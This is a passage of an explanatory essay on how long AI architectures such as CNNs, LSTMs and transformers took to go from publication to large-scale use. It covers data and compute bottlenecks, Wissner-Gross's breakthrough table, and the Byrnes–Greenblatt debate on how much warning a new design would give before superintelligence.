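All these experimenters knew in advance which parts were worth testing and had the machines to test them. In the 1980s and 1990s, machines were powerful enough only for tasks like reading digits. Karpathy's best recipe would have run for twelve days on the 1989 workstation, so LeCun's group could have tried about thirty such recipes a year. The better training methods for digits were therefore feasible then, and they would have been useful. The rerun can't show how well those methods would have worked on photographs in 1989, because a network of 9,760 weights is far too small to learn a thousand kinds of object.

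The ImageNet ablations measure the effect of each ingredient with all the others in place. They show that AlexNet could not have won by an impressive margin with much less data, with a much smaller network, or without ReLUs. They can't show how many years the lack of each ingredient delayed the field. ReLU added 7 points for a network trained on a million photographs with a GPU, but researchers in 1998 had neither that much data nor GPUs, and Karpathy found that ReLU made no real difference at their scale.

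The LSTM experiments would have been impossible in 1997. The 5,400 runs took about 24 hours each, or nearly 15 years of processor time in total. If the processors date from about 2010, Dean's growth rates for CPUs imply that a 1997 machine was some 180 times slower, so a single run would have taken half a year. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber could not have searched for missing parts in this way, which makes it less surprising that the forget gate took three more years. But the cell needed no further repair after that, so the 16-year wait that followed needs another explanation.

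The scaling comparison was even less feasible. On a mid-1990s workstation, the LSTM would have needed almost 30 years to reach a loss of 5.3, the easier of the two levels, and the largest run would have taken about 300 years. Nobody in 1997 could have found out how LSTMs behave on large amounts of text, let alone that another design would overtake them. The redesigned networks of 2025 mainly concern the later question of why the transformer replaced the LSTM so quickly after 2017. A parallel training algorithm would have sped up LSTM training on a GPU in 2016, but it doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, and it would have slowed training on a 1997 workstation.

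## Counts over many breakthroughs, and what they suggest for a new architecture

CNNs and LSTMs are only two architectures, and people tell their stories partly because the waits were so long. Learning whether such waits are normal would require measuring the lag for many breakthroughs, but the best-known attempt covers six.

### Six breakthroughs

The count comes from *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay on Edge by the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross. For each of six famous AI successes, he gave how many years earlier the main algorithm had been published and the main training dataset had become available.

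| Breakthrough | Main algorithm | Years since algorithm | Main dataset | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout, a way of searching through possible moves | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
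| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion words and symbols from web and news pages | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | Mixture of experts, which combines specialised predictors | 20 | 8.6 million documents, mostly reference works and books | 1 |
| GoogLeNet nearly matches people at classifying objects, 2014 | CNN | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
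| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, which learns the value of actions from rewards | 23 | A collection of over 50 games | 2 |
| **Average** | | **18.2** | | **2.7** |

Wissner-Gross correctly calculated that breakthroughs came, on average, about eighteen years after their algorithms were proposed and less than three years after their datasets became available. He concluded that datasets might have been the limiting factor, and that the necessary algorithms often sit in old papers until somebody has a large, good dataset to try them on. If so, he wrote, prioritizing datasets might make breakthroughs come ten times faster.

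### How far the averages can move

Wissner-Gross calls five of the six algorithms "variants" of the older ones, and the average lag depends heavily on how different a variant may be. DeepMind's Atari program combined Q-learning with a CNN, which DeepMind first described in 2013. If we date the Atari algorithm from then, and GoogLeNet's from AlexNet in 2012, the average lag falls from 18 years to 11. If we instead date hidden Markov models from 1966, when Leonard Baum and colleagues began publishing the mathematics, and CNNs from Fukushima's neocognitron in 1980, the average rises to almost 23 years.

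Wissner-Gross dates each algorithm from its first publication, but he dates Watson's documents from their latest update, the year before the quiz. The documents came from sources including Wikipedia, which opened in 2001, and Project Gutenberg, which began in 1971. Counting from Wikipedia's opening raises the average dataset lag to about 4 years, and counting from Project Gutenberg's start raises it to about 9. The lag of zero for Google's translator means only that Google collected the text in the year it used it. That will happen whenever a team builds its own dataset for a project, whether or not a lack of data had delayed progress.

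The count also omits hardware. IBM designed chess chips that let Deep Blue examine about 200 million positions a second, while the grandmaster games mainly helped it choose moves early in the game. The graphics cards used to train AlexNet were about two years old. If the count included hardware, the lags would probably be as short as those for datasets, and by the same reasoning hardware would be the limiting factor.

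Google's switch to GNMT, a few months after the essay, is a good test because Wissner-Gross couldn't have chosen it. The algorithm lag was 19 years, close to his average. But Google had been training translators on pairs of sentences since it launched its own statistical system in 2006, so the dataset lag was about ten years.

The six cases also include only successes. To show that good datasets set off breakthroughs within three years, one would need to know how many good datasets led to nothing in that time. For example, nobody credits a breakthrough to LabelMe, the other collection of annotated images from ImageNet's early years. Even the list of successes is debatable, since Microsoft did not claim to match people at transcribing recorded phone conversations until 2016, 22 years after the date in the table.

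Wissner-Gross also predicted that the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might already be enough for machines to write long stories, complete standardised exams or even pass the Turing test within a few years, if someone trained them on the right data. He was right about the timing, since language models were doing well on many such exams by 2023. But those models were transformers, an architecture that Google introduced the year after his essay, and they were trained with thousands of times as much compute as GNMT, on text that was already on the web when he wrote.

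### Larger counts, and the claim in 2025

Nobody seems to have published a larger count of such lags. The closest thing is a study described in MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?* The researchers took 113 families of algorithms that computer science textbooks treat as the most important, and traced each back as far as the 1940s. The families had eight algorithms on average, of which only a couple had improved the family's efficiency. The researchers didn't measure waiting times, but they chose their cases by a rule, so families that hardly improved stayed in the sample.

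Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, compared more than a hundred image classifiers from the previous decade on ImageNet. Every nine months, better algorithms and architectures improved results as much as doubling the compute would have. Over ten years, that would be equivalent to about 10,000 times more compute. The exact pace is uncertain, since Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain over seven years implies a doubling only about every 15 months. At either pace, researchers kept finding better methods for a benchmark whose data stayed the same, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only new datasets matter.

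That idea came back in 2025 in a stronger form. In *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, an essay reprinted by Freethink, the AI researcher Jack Morris names four breakthroughs and ties each to a new source of data. Deep networks learned from ImageNet, and transformers from the text of the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used from 2022 to turn language models into better assistants, used people's judgements of good text. The reasoning models of 2024 learned from programs that can check an answer, such as calculators and compilers. Morris argues that the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s. Forte Group's *There are no new ideas in AI, only new datasets* uses the slogan to promote the firm's data engineering.

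In Morris's own list, though, the data often existed long before the method that used it. Compilers date from the 1950s, and the web had been full of text for two decades by 2017. He also writes that without transformers, researchers might have settled for LSTMs on the same text. They could have, but they would have needed far more compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating far from small experiments, that an early transformer was 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at the compute levels of 2023. At one doubling every 6 months, making up that factor with hardware would take about four years.

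Morris's best evidence is a group that spent about a year trying hundreds of changes to a design without attention, until the design matched a transformer trained on the same data. He takes this as a sign that the dataset limits performance. But the first version evidently fell short, and it took a year of ideas to reach that limit.

### Two readings of a long lag

The lags matter today because some researchers doubt that large language models (LLMs), the transformers behind chatbots, can ever do everything a capable person can. If doing so takes a new architecture, people would like to know how long after its first publication it will have large effects.

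One reading treats the old lags as a base rate. If new designs usually take around twenty years to reach large-scale use, we should expect years of warning before the next one does. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a similar argument about technology in general. He writes that software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up, even though copies cost nothing, because many businesses wait to see how others fare or don't want to change how they work. He points to Waymo, the clear US leader in driverless taxis, whose fleet is still tiny next to the number of cars in San Francisco alone. LeCun, who is working on an alternative to LLMs, said in a 2024 interview that his plan would need at least a decade, and probably much longer, to reach human-level AI.

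Brooks, however, measures the time from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, which depends on thousands of customers. That differs from the adoption lag of an architecture. Google, for example, needed nobody's permission to put LSTMs into a translator that millions of people already used.

The other reading is that CNNs and LSTMs waited for compute and data, which are now abundant. Scott Alexander argues this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He writes that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but that most of that time went into scaling up, and "we've already scaled up". If someone invented a new kind of AI in 2030, he argues, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough compute.

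Alexander also estimates the wait for the invention itself, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. It holds that something that has lasted *a* years will probably last about as long again. In a common mathematical version, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance that something equally important appears in the next three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. Each estimate rests on a single interval, so it is hardly better than a guess, but Alexander only uses them to show that "we need a new paradigm" doesn't mean "not for decades".

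The compute figures fit his account of the transformer fairly well. Training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 3,000 times OpenAI's estimate for the production version of GNMT six years earlier. At the pace Sevilla and colleagues found after 2010, compute would grow that much in just under six years. If GPT-4's training lasted three months, the same machines could in principle have done the arithmetic for AlexNet in a fifth of a second and for the production GNMT in about 45 minutes. But Alexander's list of landmarks also includes RLHF in 2022, so a training method may have been missing for part of the five years too.

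Steven Byrnes (2025), who studies the safety of brain-like AI, goes much further in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at working things out in essentially every field. He expects a different learning algorithm, perhaps resembling that of the human cortex, to get there with a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. He guesses that once the new approach does anything impressive, it would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research, and he expects the step from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence to take two years at most. In his view, the old bottlenecks, such as building huge data centres and training enough experts to use them, wouldn't apply.

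A thousandth of GPT-4's compute is 2 × 10²² FLOP, only about three times what Google may have used for GNMT. So if Byrnes is right, companies have been able to afford the necessary training for most of a decade, and only the idea is missing. One objection is that someone would have found the idea by now. Byrnes concedes that hugely profitable breakthroughs are rarely made many years later than they could have been, but he points to a few examples, including wheels on suitcases. Residual connections are a smaller example, since Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had used a similar trick in the LSTM's memory cell in 1997.

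In a reply to Byrnes's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that weaker versions of any new design would come first. People would run them on very large clusters long before anyone made them efficient, and might combine them with LLMs. He expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming computer could train a superintelligence. He adds that modern LLMs took many years of work to develop, even though one could explain their core in 30 pages.

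Greenblatt also uses Go as a comparison, estimating that going from a skilled player to far beyond the best human took something like 30 to 300 times more compute. That is a lot, though a company that already owned the machines could supply it quickly. He puts the chance of a small team suddenly reaching superintelligence within two weeks on modest hardware at about 3%, though he says this view isn't very stable. He gives about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there will be a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress.

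Byrnes replied that weaker versions would come first, but that nobody would find them impressive until the work was almost done. This is the most important disagreement for judging how much warning there would be, and the history of CNNs and LSTMs is relevant to it.

### What carries over from the two cases

CNNs and LSTMs gave much less warning than their total lags of 23 and 19 years suggest, because only two or three years passed between a clear result and large-scale use. A pure deep CNN won its first contest in 2011, and most vision researchers had switched by about 2014. LSTMs first beat a phrase-based translator on a large task in 2014, and Google launched GNMT two years later. Before 2011, most experts didn't see CNNs as a warning of anything. Banks were already using them to read cheques, which supports Greenblatt's claim that weak versions come first, but vision researchers carried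 on as before, which is roughly what Byrnes would expect.

Compute no longer seems to be scarce, at least for the leading companies. This matters most for trial and error. The 5,400 LSTM runs that showed which parts of the cell were necessary would have been infeasible in 1997 but are a minor expense today. Researchers should therefore find missing pieces such as the forget gate faster.

Some problems, though, appear only at full size. Google had to build deeper networks to discover that plain LSTM layers stop working well beyond four. Transformers had the same kind of trouble. When a company gets more compute, it has to decide how to divide it between more weights and more training data. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the advice Kaplan and others gave in 2020 favoured weights too much, partly because they had tested small networks. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the two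 should grow equally. The mistake wasted little compute at the sizes Kaplan's group had tested, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it would have raised the compute needed at the scale of 2023 by a factor of 3.7. It took two years to correct, even though the field had plenty of money and clever people.

Their results also suggest that a better architecture may look only modestly better in a small experiment. Someone has to pay for a large run before the advantage is obvious, and a company with a good LLM may prefer to spend the money on the next LLM. Alexander expects the leading companies to avoid risking new approaches while LLMs keep improving with scale. If the improvement stops, he expects them to take a few months to try whatever proposals they already have. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten agreed that the search won't get full effort until scaling stops bringing improvements.

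CNNs and LSTMs faced established rivals too. Support vector machines recognized digits about as well as CNNs in 1998, and phrase-based translators could learn from far more text than an LSTM could. Cheap compute doesn't remove this obstacle and may make it worse, because today's rival has had much more money and tuning than support vector machines did.

Software and hardware can help or hinder a new architecture. LeCun and Bottou had to write their own simulator, while a student today can build an unusual network with free software in an afternoon. But engineers have tuned much of that software, and many of the chips, for the large matrix multiplications in transformers. A design that needs other operations may run slowly until someone finds a way to speed it up, as Danieli and colleagues did for LSTMs in 2025. Until then, researchers might mistake the slowness for a flaw in the design.

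There are also far more researchers now. Eleven teams entered the first ImageNet contest in 2010, and by then interest in neural networks had been low for more than a decade. Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers roughly offsets the fact that the easy ideas are found first. But more researchers help a neglected design only if some of them work on it.

### Designs with no end date

Only designs that reached large-scale use have an adoption lag to measure. Suppose researchers published ten architectures in 1990, two of which reached large-scale use after 20 years, while the other eight still had not after 30. The average lag of the successes is 20 years, but the ten designs have waited a total of 280 years for two successes, or 140 years per success. Someone who expects a new architecture to take over in 20 years would usually be wrong, because most new architectures never take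 over.

This weakens both readings. Advocates of the base rate can't conclude that the next important design will take as long as CNNs did, because the well-known cases are known for their long delays. Advocates of the compute-shortage view can't assume that an old design would have worked on modern machines. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues presented capsule networks in 2017 as an answer to some weaknesses of CNNs. Nine years later, despite abundant compute, capsule networks have no known large-scale use.

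Recent successes also bias the counts toward short lags. Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and by the end of 2018 both Google and OpenAI had used it to train well-known language models. This doesn't show that lags have become shorter, because no design from 2017 can have shown a lag of more than nine years by now. If another architecture from that year has a lag of twenty years, it can't be counted until 2037.
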